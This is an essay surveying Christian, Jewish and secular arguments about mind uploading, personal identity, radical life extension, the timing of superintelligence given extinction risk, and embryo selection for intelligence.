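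Villegas distinguishes three kinds of digital immortality, and the puzzle is serious only for the strong kind, in which the digital person is fully conscious and keeps changing. In the weak kind, a machine such as a chatbot gives preprogrammed responses, and nobody would think it conscious. A "mimetic" copy reproduces the person perfectly but does not develop. Mladin describes a 2020 South Korean documentary featuring an avatar that belongs to the weak kind. Technologists and a child actor used a mother's photographs and memories of her dead seven-year-old daughter, Na-yeon, to create the virtual-reality avatar, which asked the mother, "Where have you been?" The documentary maker said he was trying to remember the girl rather than recreate her. A patternist would agree that the avatar was not Na-yeon, since it contained almost nothing of her pattern.

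Critics often accuse patternists of believing in a soul that can leave the body. Mladin finds an "implicit dualistic anthropology" in transhumanism, though he also accuses it of reducing the mind to the brain. Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, explains how both charges can be partly true. Supporters of uploading assume that a mind's structure makes it the mind it is, and that it always needs some material but not the particular material it started in. Most of them are materialists, so they do not believe in a separate spiritual substance. They think a mind can move from one material to another roughly as a melody can pass from a piano to a violin.

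### The soul as the form of a living body

The main Catholic alternative is hylomorphism, the view from Aristotle and Aquinas that a human being is one substance, with the soul as its form and the body as its matter. *Transhumanization, Personal Identity, and the Afterlife* contrasts René Descartes's view that I am a thinking thing that happens to have a body with Aquinas's view that I am a rational animal. The International Theological Commission follows Aquinas when it writes that the immortal soul "unifies and organises matter into a living body".

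In Aquinas's sense, a form is what makes the parts of a brain a single living human being, and it exists in that human being, not in a description of one. A scanner could record the pattern in which those parts were arranged, but not the form. Aristotle said that an eye that cannot see is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue. By the same reasoning, a scan of a dead brain is a record of someone who has died, and running it would produce only a moving, talking image of that person.

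Hylomorphism also offers an answer to Kurzweil's puzzle. He considered whether he was the molecules or the pattern, but not whether he was the organism. A living body takes in and expels matter, and its continuous life makes it the same body from one year to the next. Copying interrupts that life. It is harder to say whether slowly replacing neurons with electronics would also interrupt it.

Some secular philosophers, known as animalists, also think that we are organisms and that we go wherever the organism goes. The religious view adds a soul that can outlast the body. Some evangelicals reach a similar conclusion about uploading from scripture, with less metaphysics. Christ Over All's *Can I Upload My Consciousness into the Body of a Dog?* argues from the creation story in Genesis that human beings are embodied by nature.

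A stronger version of the objection is that an upload would have no mind at all. Žalec borrows the philosopher John Searle's analogy that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, so a simulation of consciousness makes no consciousness. A patternist can answer that a simulated calculator really adds. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like sugar or more like arithmetic, and nobody has found a way to settle it. Žalec points out that there is no evidence of consciousness without biological processes such as metabolism. That is a reason for doubt, but it is hard to know what such evidence would look like. Kurzweil himself thinks that any detector of consciousness would have philosophical assumptions built into it.

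Some Christians also appeal to embodied cognition, a field of research on how thinking depends on the body beyond the brain. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Embodied Cognition Support a Hylomorphic View of the Soul?* (2022) argues that the field's findings favour hylomorphism over both Descartes's dualism and physicalism, the view that people are wholly physical. The findings count against the idea that a mind could do without a body. But they don't show that the body has to be flesh, and they are awkward for anyone who believes a soul can go on thinking between death and resurrection.

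### Is the idea of uploading incoherent?

Mladin goes further than most critics and calls uploading incoherent "on both scientific and philosophical grounds". He takes much of the science from Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches science and religion. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how readily neurons fire, and neurons also fire spontaneously for reasons scientists do not understand. The gut has a large nervous system of its own. Herzfeld concludes that a complete model of the mind would have to include the brain, the gut and the gut's millions of bacteria.

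This is a good argument against the view that a map of the brain's wiring would be enough. It does not show that the idea of uploading is incoherent, or self-contradictory, like the idea of a married bachelor. A longer list of things to simulate makes an extremely hard job harder. Some of the list may also have little to do with identity. A patient can lose a colon to surgery or many bacteria to antibiotics, and no one doubts that it is still the same person.

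Patternists need to explain which details count. Žalec reports a calculation that sending the data in an entire human body over a 6G network would take 700,000 times the age of the universe. A patternist will reply that most of this data is irrelevant, and Kurzweil speaks of copying only the "salient" details, but someone has to decide which details are salient. People survive forgetting, learning and changing their opinions, so survival cannot require an exact match. If a 99% match is enough, it is unclear why 90% would not be, and at some point the copy would merely be similar to the person who died.

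Mladin's philosophical argument starts from psychologists' finding that early attachments shape a child's sense of self. He infers that identity exists between people as well as within them, and he extends this web of relationships to all living things. To upload a person would therefore be "to 'upload' the entire cosmos", which no computer could store. This argument proves too much, because it implies that a person could not survive a large change in their relationships, and most people who reach old age have been through one. A widow who emigrates loses her husband, her neighbours and her landscape. She may say that she feels like a different person, but she is still the person who lost them. Relationships help to explain what someone is like, but a person can survive losing many of them.

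Mladin also doubts that an upload would feel that its memories were its own. An accurate upload surely would, because the original did. Kurzweil's copy remembers having been Ray, but it is much less clear that it really was Ray.

### One scan, two uploads

Suppose that a laboratory scans Anna, who dies in the process, and starts the file on two computers. Call the uploads A and B. Each remembers Anna's childhood and each expects to be Anna. If having her pattern is enough to be Anna, then:

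1. A is Anna, and B is Anna.
2. If A and Anna are one and the same person, and so are B and Anna, then A and B are one and the same person.
3. But A and B are two people. The laboratory can switch A off while B carries on a conversation.

The conclusion in step 2 contradicts step 3, so having Anna's pattern cannot be enough to be Anna. Perhaps only one of them is Anna, but the pattern could not determine which, because they both started with all of it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made this argument in the 1950s about two brothers who both seem to have the memories of Guy Fawkes. It does not depend on any premise about God or the soul.

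The physicist Frank Tipler believes that a computer at the end of time will emulate everyone who has ever lived. *A Rapture of the Nerds?* (Paura, 2019) explains that Tipler appeals to Leibniz's rule that things which nobody can distinguish in any way are identical, and infers that a perfect emulation of him would be a continuation of him. But Leibniz's rule applies only to things that share every property, including their location and history. A and B are in different machines, so they are identical only in the sense that two new coins are, which are alike but still separate things.

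Patternists could add a rule that an upload is the original person only if exactly one upload exists. Then A would be Anna if the laboratory ran the file once, but not if a technician next door ran it again. Anna's survival would depend on something that makes no difference to A and that A might never hear about. The rule avoids the contradiction, but patternists who adopt it concede that the pattern alone does not make anyone the person they are.

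Other patternists accept that people can branch, so that Anna goes on as both A and B. On this view a person is like a novel, which survives as long as one copy does. The view is consistent, but it changes what it means to survive. If the laboratory deleted A while B was still running, Anna would not have died, even if A had begged it to stop. Kurzweil's sleeper could get the same reassurance. The view also raises practical problems, such as whether B would be guilty of a fraud that A committed, and which of them would be married to Anna's husband. Žalec asks how many copies of one person could correspond to the image of God. That is easier to answer if the uploads are two people, since each could have their own dignity.

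Some philosophers have suggested instead that two people already shared Anna's body and all her experiences before the scan separated them. On this view A and B are different people, but the number of people in a room today can depend on whether someone there is scanned next year.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, gave the most radical reply, that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his examples, a machine scans him and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica, but the scanner damages the heart of the man on Earth, who will die within days. Parfit held that this man should regard his prospects as roughly as good as ordinary survival, because someone will continue his memories, character and plans. An upload would then give a person most of what they wanted from survival. But on Parfit's view the critics are still right that the upload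 is not the person who was scanned. Anna dies, even though two people carry on where she left off.

Parfit believed that the Buddha would have agreed with him. Buddhists traditionally deny that any lasting self underlies a life, which might make uploading seem less threatening. In a Buddhist criticism quoted in Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?* (2024), Neela Bhattacharya Saxena objects that digital immortality "promises only more of the same", a life of stress and frustrated craving, when people need freedom from craving. Her objection would apply even if the upload were certainly the same person.

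### Why is resurrection not also a copy?

Christians believe that God will raise people whose bodies decayed centuries ago. Suppose Anna died in 1300 and God one day makes a living woman with Anna's body, memories and character. A patternist can fairly ask why this woman is Anna and not a copy of her. An all-powerful God could presumably make two such women, and the argument about A and B would then apply to them too.

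The traditional answer is that Anna's soul exists throughout the interval and God joins it to a body again. Because the soul is a particular thing and not a description, it cannot belong to two women at once. If God made two, at most one would be Anna, even if no one else could tell which. This belief avoids the contradiction, though it offers no test that anyone could carry out. A sceptic may feel that the soul has been brought in to give the right answer, but Christians had other reasons for believing in souls long before anyone thought of uploading.

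Followers of Aquinas disagree about whether Anna exists between her death and her resurrection. Paura reads Aquinas as teaching that the human person continues to exist after the soul leaves the body, because the separation is temporary. Zoll (2023), in *Why the Dead Have Not Ceased to Exist*, describes a dispute between "survivalists", who agree, and "corruptionists", who think that a separated soul is not enough for the human being to survive. According to the corruptionists, Anna stops existing in 1300 and starts again at the resurrection. Even so, the risen woman has Anna's soul, which no upload could have. *Transhumanization, Personal Identity, and the Afterlife* tries to fill the gap in her existence by proposing that between death and resurrection a person consists of the soul and something else, which may be God himself or a special grace.

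John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, tried to do without a separable soul. He imagined a man who vanishes in one country just as someone exactly like him, with all his memories, appears in another. Hick thought the man's friends would reasonably conclude that he was the same man. Next he imagined that the man dies and the exact likeness appears elsewhere on Earth, and finally that God creates the likeness in another world. He called this likeness a "replica", in quotation marks, and stipulated that a person can have only one, which cannot exist at the same time as the original. That is the patternists' rule about exactly one upload, so if it works for Hick, it also works for Kurzweil. Christians may trust God never to make a second replica, and patternists may trust a law against running a file twice, but neither kind of trust explains why a second copy would stop the first from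 being Anna.

The English physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne comes closer still to patternism. Mladin quotes him describing the soul as an "almost infinitely complex, dynamic, information-bearing pattern" that organises the body's matter at any one time. Polkinghorne thought that this pattern breaks up at death, but that God remembers it and will embody it again in a new creation. This is very nearly Kurzweil's proposal, with God's memory in place of a data centre, and Mladin notices the resemblance. He suggests picturing God as a kind of supercomputer, the only one that could upload a whole person and all their relationships. But if God could do this, the idea is coherent and only beyond human power.

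Someone who agrees with Polkinghorne can still object to uploading on the grounds that engineers would capture only part of the pattern, while God would know all of it, and that people may be wrong to attempt God's work. But this critic cannot consistently say that restoring a pattern in new material never brings back the same person.

Other Christians who reject a separable soul have a similar problem. Ted Peters, the Lutheran theologian who wrote the Patheos essay, says that "Death is total" and that nobody's mind escapes it. He uses St Paul's comparison of the dead body to a seed, which is buried and comes up as something far more splendid. But a plant grows out of its seed without a break, and a body that has turned to dust does not seem to leave anything for the risen body to grow from. Peters says there is both continuity and discontinuity, and that people should trust God's promise.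 Trust may be reasonable for a believer, but it does not explain what makes the risen person the same person who died.

Both sides have difficulty saying what to restore when illness or injury has already changed the pattern. Sloane (2023), in *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope*, writes about his brother Alisdair, who suffered a severe brain injury in a bicycle accident at eight and died shortly before he turned eighteen. An upload of Alisdair as he was after the accident would have struggled to understand a virtual world. To repair him, somebody would have had to decide which abilities to give him and what he should have been like, without any record of the adult he might have become.

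Sloane admits that Christians who hope for healing face much the same question. Some theologians of disability argue that a disability can be so much a part of someone that removing it would remove the person. Sloane disagrees, citing the risen Jesus, whose wounds he takes to be healed but still visible. He expects God to heal his brother without erasing the traces of the life he led. Like Peters, Sloane doubts that a soul survives between death and resurrection, so he relies on God to preserve who Alisdair was. A patternist would be trusting an engineer with the same kind of task, but with much less reason for confidence.

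Villegas concludes that the real division between Christian theologians and transhumanists is over supernaturalism, or how far God steps in to direct what people do. This describes well how Polkinghorne differs from Kurzweil, since they largely agree about what a person is but disagree about who could restore one. It does not fit the followers of Aquinas, who think Kurzweil is wrong about what a person is.

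Only some believers can therefore consistently object that an upload would be just a copy. People who believe in a soul that passes from this life to the next can do so, as can animalists who expect death to be the end. Christians who believe in resurrection without a separable soul need to explain what God does that a perfect copying machine would not. They might answer that God somehow preserves or restores the same organism, but then they have to base their objection on that and explain how a body can be the same one after it has decayed.

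### Neo-Gnosticism and the simulated body

Even if an upload were the same person, religious critics might think it had lost something essential. The ancient Gnostics were religious teachers, mostly of the second and third centuries, who tended to regard the material world as a mistake and hoped the spirit would escape it. Pope Francis called similar modern attitudes "neo-Gnosticism", and the commission finds many features of it in transhumanism and posthumanism. The commission says neo-Gnostics want to free people from dependence and limitation by separating them from the body, the cosmos, community and history.

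The commission makes the charge partly because it worries that people may come to see self-awareness as information that they can transfer to digital media "more resistant than human flesh". It also says that transhumanist dreams rest on a "knowledge without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense", and it warns against treating the body as an obstacle rather than an integral part of who someone is. Moravec's remark about jelly fits this description well.

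Other transhumanists reject it. In a passage Sloane quotes, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote with others, calls it a common misunderstanding that uploads would have no bodies, and says that only "neurotic body-loathers" could want that. An upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations as a biological one, enjoy food and drink, and have sex "as gloriously messy as one could wish". Although Sloane is a critic of uploading, he agrees that "disembodied" is the wrong word. Uploads would be "otherwise-embodied", since they would need a lot of hardware and energy, and their virtual worlds would probably imitate the physical one. A simulated body would also address the physicist Michio Kaku's fear that a brain without a body would go mad, like a prisoner in solitary confinement.

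Paura considers whether this would satisfy a Christian. If an emulated person lived in a perfect simulation and took it for the real world, he writes, they would avoid the "gnostic temptation", because they would experience everything through a body and its senses. He ultimately rejects the idea because he thinks emulations would either be "pale imitations", tied like puppets to their programmers, or become independent and form a new species with its own purposes. But his evidence comes mostly from social robots such as Paro, a mechanical baby seal that comforts patients. Programmers gave Paro its responses, whereas an accurate emulation would get its sympathies and stubbornness from the scanned brain, so it is hard to see why it would be more of a puppet than the original person.

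Žalec offers a better argument. He distinguishes the body as an object from the "lived body", the body that a person feels from within and perceives the world through. You can't put it down and walk away, as you can with a hammer. Žalec doubts that any digital medium could provide a lived body, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. People who have lost an arm often still feel pain in it, and he counts this phantom arm as part of the lived body. If a nervous system can produce the feeling of an arm that is not there, an accurate emulation of that system might too. He also cites a philosopher who thinks that prostheses can become part of the lived body, so it need not consist entirely of flesh.

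Giving uploads a simulated body answers the complaint that they would feel nothing, but it does less to answer the commission's complaint about ownership. In discussing cosmetic surgery and other ways of remodelling the body, the commission describes a person who "is no longer his or her body but 'owns' a body", and who changes it according to the tastes of the moment. An upload would have the same relation to its simulated body, which it could easily swap for another. Whether that is a loss depends on whether people ought to receive their bodies as something given. Many Christians think they should, but the *FAQ* gives transhumanists no reason to agree.

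Sloane's other criticism does not require the reader to share his faith. Christians traditionally believe that after death they are in God's hands. In a virtual world, the people who built it would control any rewards and punishments, and residents would be subject to their "flawed values". The television series *Upload*, which Mladin discusses, imagines a commercial version in which the poor go into digital solitary confinement when their credit runs out. The commission accuses transhumanists of wanting to escape all dependence, but an upload would depend on its hosts for its body, its surroundings and its continued life.

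## Is it wrong to try to end ageing and death?

Most people who want to live much longer hope to do so in their own bodies, so the problem of copies does not arise for them. If a doctor made Anna young again, she would still be the same person. Religious objections to this kind of life extension concern whether such a long life would be good for people and whether they should seek it.

In 2013, the Pew Research Center looked at 18 major American religious groups and found that none had issued an official statement on radical life extension, meaning healthy life far beyond the present maximum lifespan. Most of the argument therefore comes from individual theologians and rabbis, and from two popes.

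### Three aims

Critics often treat three different aims as one: curing the diseases of old age, living far longer than anyone has, and never dying.

Medicine might achieve the first two, but even a complete cure for ageing would not achieve the third, because people would still die of other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If a treatment kept everyone at that rate, they would live for roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

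The first two aims are harder to separate in practice. Wohns (2025) observes in *Should Aging Be Treated?* that anti-ageing has recently become a legitimate focus of medical science. Researchers are testing whether existing diabetes and leukaemia drugs also slow ageing. A drug that slowed ageing enough to prevent dementia would probably lengthen life too, whatever the patient took it for.

Leon Kass, a Jewish physician and bioethicist, doubts that people can keep even the third aim separate. In *L’Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), he asks how many extra years would be reasonable. He argues that nobody would refuse ten healthy years, or another five after that, and he finds no principled place to stop. He concludes that even a modest wish for more years expresses a desire never to grow old and die. He also thinks that someone who asked only for good health until the end would find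 death more of an outrage when it came.

He may be right about the psychology. But not everyone who can't say how much money would be enough wants an infinite amount, and a cure for Alzheimer's is not wrong just because some patients will later want more.

### Limits, compassion and seriousness

In paragraphs 118 to 122 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV teaches that compassion and love mature through human limits. For example, parents learn patience from a baby who can do nothing for itself, and some people become close to their father only when he needs help getting dressed.

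If this were a reason to leave human limits alone, it would count most heavily against curing the diseases of age, because frail and confused people need the most care. Leo surely does not mean that. Smallpox also led people to risk their lives nursing one another, and nobody thinks the vaccinators were wrong to end it. His defenders can answer that love may grow in a bad condition without making it worth keeping. That seems right, but then the love that grows around frailty is not a reason to preserve it.

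A narrower claim still stands, which is that people who regard every limit as a defect will become worse at loving. This could be as true of someone who hopes to live to 90 as of someone who hopes to live to 300. A person who lived to 300 would also have experienced limits, such as starting life helpless, losing friends to accidents, and being unable to make anyone love them.

Kass's own argument is about time, so the comparison with vaccines weakens it less. He leaves life after death aside and argues that mortality is good for each person. He thinks it keeps people interested in life, and doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. He also thinks it makes people serious, because knowing that their days are limited gives them a reason to make them count, whereas Homer's immortal gods live "shallow and rather frivolous lives". Kass allows that learning and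 the best friendships might go on growing indefinitely.

This applies to living far longer, and even more to never dying. One reply is that medicine has already lengthened life without making it trivial. The Protestant theologian Todd Daly wrote in Christianity Today in 2011 that life expectancy for most people had doubled since the mid-nineteenth century. However, much of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, so it is weak evidence of what an extra century of adulthood would be like.

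A better reply is that people with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would still not know when they would die. In *Life extension and the burden of mortality* (2013), Sauchelli concludes that Kass has said nothing substantial against the desirability of life-extending technologies. That is a little harsh, since people might tire of a career or even a marriage after 200 years, and nobody has lived long enough to find out. But boredom would be a reason for bored people to stop treatment, and it is hard to see why anyone else should go without it.

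### Endless life and eternal life

Benedict XVI (2007), in *Spe Salvi*, his encyclical on hope, asks whether people really want to live for ever. In paragraphs 10 to 12 he grants that they want to postpone death for as long as possible, but thinks going on endlessly looks "more like a curse than a gift". He compares eternal life to plunging into an ocean of infinite love, where before and after no longer exist, rather than to an endless series of days.

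This objection is to confusing endless life with heaven, which many transhumanists do not do because they do not believe in heaven. It does not apply to a woman who would like to be 130 and see her great-grandchildren grow up. Benedict also says that postponing death more or less indefinitely would put the earth in an impossible situation and would not benefit the individual. The claim about the earth depends on how many children people have. For the claim about the individual, he draws on St Ambrose, who thought that immortality without grace would be a burden. A reader who does not share Ambrose's view of grace would need another reason to believe that immortality would be a burden.

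Peter Thiel, an investor who has funded both ageing research and Yudkowsky's institute, argued in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that orthodox Christianity objects to transhumanism for not going far enough, because it would change the body but not the soul. He also said that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament, and that he took the Judeo-Christian inspiration to be about overcoming nature. If Thiel is right, this objection implies that a long life is insufficient, but it gives Christians no reason to refuse one.

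Defenders of life extension often quote St Paul, who calls death "the last enemy". The verse is hard to reconcile with Kass's view that mortality is a blessing, but it does not call for anti-ageing research, because Paul expected Christ to destroy death. Paul also wrote that "to die is gain", and the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *To Live Is Gain* (2006) raises the question of whether a supporter of life extension would have to call him a "radical mortalist". The Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's *Trying to Live Forever?* (2019) describes an "odd tension" for Christians, who see death both as an enemy to fight and as part of being an embodied creature. In practice, most Christians fight each illness as it comes and accept that one will eventually kill them, and they could do the same if they lived to 150.

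### Long lives for a few

Christianity Today's *Bryan Johnson Is Going to Die* (2025) discusses a technology entrepreneur who reportedly spends $2 million a year on his health in the hope of not dying. Few people could afford to do the same. Kass mentions critics who fear a world divided into mortals and immortals, and Daly asks whether anyone should pursue longevity while millions of children lack basic immunisations.

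This objection applies to all three aims, since new treatments for the diseases of age are often expensive too. It also applies to existing medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. That is unjust, but people usually conclude that poor countries should get more medicine, not that rich countries should have less. While money is short, the objection is a good reason to pay for vaccines first.

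Sharing the treatment would not solve the problem of long-lived dictators, though. Death eventually removes every dictator, but one who stayed healthy until 300 might rule for ten generations.

### Todd Daly on the ageing body

Daly concedes that the Bible, as he reads it, does not forbid anyone to live to 150. In the Old Testament long life is a reward for obedience, and in the Gospels Jesus heals the sick and raises the dead. God, Daly says, "does not indicate a normative life span".

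Daly follows the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who held that people learn what human nature is by looking at Jesus. Jesus ate, drank and aged, so Daly infers that it is good and fitting for human beings to be finite. But Jesus also died in his thirties, and nobody thinks that is a fitting age for everyone to die. His example may show that ageing is no disgrace, but not that slowing it would be wrong.

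Daly's more interesting argument is about how people lengthen their lives. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, believed that Adam's soul had slowed the decay of his body as long as it obeyed God, and that fasting could recover some of this effect. He admired the hermit Antony, who lived to 105. Biologists have since found that animals live longer on very little food, and companies hope to sell a pill that has the same effect without the hunger. But the hermits' long life was a by-product of a discipline meant to free them from the fear of death and make them love others more, and the pill would provide only the long life.

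Daly says in *Chasing Methuselah*, a Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity interview about his book of the same name, that whether Christians should slow ageing is "not really a yes or no question". He asks whether people who used the technology would be less likely to trust God or to lay down their lives for someone else. This is a fair question, because a person with a thousand years ahead has more to lose by jumping into a river to save a child. But young people have more years to lose than old people, and they are not obviously less brave. Slowing ageing with technology might also let people avoid some discipline, but so does taking a statin while continuing to eat butter, and few Christians think that is a reason to withhold the statin.

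Daly was surprised to find that the scientific search for longer life began partly with a Christian, Francis Bacon. Bacon, a seventeenth-century philosopher of science, hoped that practical knowledge would restore the long lives of Adam and the patriarchs. Mercer, who reviewed the book, quotes its contrast between Bacon, who tried to regain Eden "by working against the body", and the hermits, who worked with it. On this account both wanted long life, and Daly objects mostly to how Bacon treated the body.

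### The Jewish duty to save life

Jewish law requires people to break the Sabbath to save a life, a duty called *pikuach nefesh*. Longevity History's *Longevity and the Jewish tradition* cites this duty to argue that pursuing even radical life extension has strong roots in Judaism. In *Sexual issues in Jewish law*, Jacob and Zemer quote Barry Freundel, an Orthodox rabbi, who says that life is arguably "an infinite value" and that a longer one leaves more time for good deeds. He sees no difference between lengthening life through genetics and doing so through better treatment of disease. Kass recalls that a professor at a leading rabbinical seminary went further at a conference in 2000, saying that Judaism would welcome the pursuit of immortality without reservation.

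In the Orthodox Jewish journal Tradition (2025), Shlomo Zuckier also views life extension favourably, but for a different reason. He draws on Joseph Soloveitchik, an influential twentieth-century American rabbi, to suggest that extending life through medicine fits a vision of reducing suffering and approaching redemption.

The Sabbath rule is hard to extend to ending ageing, because the person being rescued is in danger now, while a healthy forty-year-old who takes a drug to reach 150 is not. Freundel's comparison with ordinary treatment supports treating the diseases of old age more than it supports living for centuries. Even in a hospital, the duty to save life has limits. "Is Old Age a Disease?", an essay in Jacob and Zemer's *Aging and the aged in Jewish law*, considers a ruling by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein and suggests that doctors who cannot treat two patients at once should choose the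 one whose life they can save.

Other Jewish thinkers side with Kass. Elliot Dorff, a Conservative rabbi, argued in a talk that seeking immortality weakens people's sense of having deadlines, according to *The Jewish View of Life Extension* in the Atlanta Jewish Times. In *Becoming Yet More Like God*, Dorff (2009) quotes the passage in Genesis where God drives Adam out of Eden so that he will not eat from the tree of life "and live forever". However, that passage is about living forever rather than living longer, and Genesis says two chapters later that Methuselah lived to 969.

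Some of the disagreement is about children. A Tikvah podcast in which Rabbi Meir Soloveichik discusses Kass's essay presents the family as the most powerful Jewish answer to mortality. In *A Jewish Approach to Anti-Aging Interventions*, Weiner (2025) notes a rabbinic opinion that people will have no duty to have children in the messianic age, when nobody dies. That would ease the worry about overpopulation, but anyone who sees children as the answer to death would probably not want a world where people had stopped having them.

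### What a year's delay would cost

Superintelligence could speed up medicine enormously, so people who hope to escape ageing have a reason to want it soon, but also a reason to wait if it might kill everyone. Bostrom noticed this conflict in 2002 and left it unresolved. In his 2026 paper, he analyses it for people alive now.

We can do a simple version of the sum if we assume that a successful superintelligence would end death at once. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Since 62/82 is about 0.76, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

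The figures are sound, but the rule is slightly too strict, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let *p* be the risk if developers launch now, *q* the risk if they wait a year, and *d* the share of people who die in that year, about 0.0076. Waiting saves more lives when:

(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*)

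The delay only has to cut the risk by 0.61 percentage points if the risk after waiting would still be 20%, or by 0.38 points if it would still be 50%.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so he could accept a risk of up to 97%. With only 20 extra years to gain, the limit falls to 33%. The case for accepting such a high risk therefore depends mostly on the hope of living for many centuries.

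In the model, a longer delay is best when waiting can make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only about eight months.

That last result depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people, or one in 40, die each year, which gives an average remaining lifespan of 40 years. The true figure is about 0.76%, because most people alive today are young and will die much later. In his model, when the risk is small, a one-year delay must reduce it by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, roughly three times as much as in the simple calculation. With realistic death rates, the eight months become about ten years. Bostrom's more complex models also allow for impatience, better quality of life and bursts of safety progress, and he advises readers not to fixate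 on the specific numbers.

Life extension can also be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom points out that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay does now. People who want governments to slow AI down therefore have a reason to support research on ageing.

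In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more qualified. It means that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely.

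### Premises a theologian would reject

Bostrom sets theology aside as "arcane", along with aliens and simulations. A theologian could accept all his calculations and still reject several of his premises.

Christian and Jewish moralists usually distinguish between letting someone die of old age and exposing them to a deadly risk they never agreed to. Some transhumanists count all deaths alike, however they happen. Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for governor of California in 2026, regards opposition to life extension research as tantamount to "involuntary manslaughter", according to Dartmouth Apologia's *Transhumanism and the Human Spirit*. But if only total years of life mattered, it would be right to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person, more than if everyone lived another 40. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence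 to risky heart surgery, but a heart patient consents to the operation, while AI developers would put everyone at risk, including people who had not consented.

The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Anyone who believes that God told human beings to be fruitful and multiply will think that extinction destroys more than the lives of people now alive. Many secular people agree, and Bostrom says that existential risk becomes the central concern once future generations are counted. Counting them makes a delay much easier to justify.

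Many theologians would also deny that more years are always better. Bostrom considers a version of this view, the "full cup", which holds that a person who has lived about seventy years gains little from living longer. If that were true, he says, the best date for superintelligence would be significantly later. He rejects it because old people's readiness to die may come from illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Daly says that "longevity is not an absolute good", though he does not rely on the full cup, since he thinks the Bible sets no normal lifespan. Freundel's view raises a different problem. If every life has infinite value, then 62 million lives are worth no less than 82 million, and the comparison fails.

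Finally, Christians do not believe that the dead have lost everything. This does not strengthen the case for delay, because the people who die while waiting and the people whom a superintelligence killed would all rise again. If the hope of resurrection makes every death half as bad, it halves the losses in both cases, and the answer is still 0.76.

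## Is it right to engineer people for higher intelligence?

Most religious objections to cognitive enhancement, which means raising mental ability above the normal range, concern decisions parents make for a child they cannot consult, such as choosing one embryo in ten or paying a laboratory to edit one. An adult who takes a drug in the hope of living to 150, by contrast, is risking their own health. The objections have different premises, and some apply to only one or two of the techniques.

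### The child as a gift

The International Theological Commission writes that life in a family is "given, not produced", and that every human being starts out as a child who had no part in coming into existence. It also writes that a child "is not a void to be filled". The commission would rather societies gave families the means to raise children than planned a better kind of human being.

One religious objection is that a child is a gift, people should accept a gift as it comes, and parents who select for intelligence refuse to do so. Someone who isn't religious could accept much of this argument, and the American political philosopher Michael Sandel makes a similar one without relying on God. He thinks that having children teaches people to live with what they did not choose, and that picking a child's traits would turn parenthood into a form of control.

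The second premise is the weak one. Parents who have a surgeon repair their baby's cleft palate do not accept the baby exactly as it was born, and the commission does not object to them. It could answer that these parents accept the child and reject only the defect, but parents who want a cleverer child may also love the child they get.

American evangelicals have a version of the gift argument that makes the problem clearer. In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on IVF. *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies* affirms that all children are gifts from God, "no matter the circumstances of their conception". If so, a selected child is as much a gift as any other, and selection can at most damage the parents' ability to see this.

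That is still a reason for concern. Parents who have paid a company to rank ten embryos will expect something for their money. The likely gain of 4 to 7 IQ points is smaller than the usual difference between siblings, so many couples won't notice any benefit. If they feel cheated by their daughter's school report, the commission was right about them. But many parents who didn't select an embryo are also bitterly disappointed by their children's school reports.

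### The other nine embryos

A couple who choose one embryo out of ten have nine left over, which clinics usually freeze and often destroy. *Dignitas Personae*, a 2008 instruction on bioethics from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, opens with the principle that every human being has the dignity of a person from conception to natural death. It therefore condemns testing embryos in order to discard some of them, which it treats as a form of abortion. It also rejects even IVF that destroys no embryos, because Catholic teaching holds that a child should come from the sexual union of husband and wife.

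The objection to embryo selection is overwhelming if an embryo a few days old has the moral status of a person, and it fails if the embryo does not. A programme that created ten embryos for each of 10,000 selected children would leave 90,000 embryos unselected. Jewish and Muslim authorities mostly think an early embryo does not have that status. The Talmud describes the embryo before the fortieth day as mere water, and many Muslim jurists believe that the soul arrives 120 days after conception. Secular critics add that an early embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to see how it could already be one particular person. Catholic philosophers reply that a flatworm is one flatworm before it is cut, even though cutting it can produce two.

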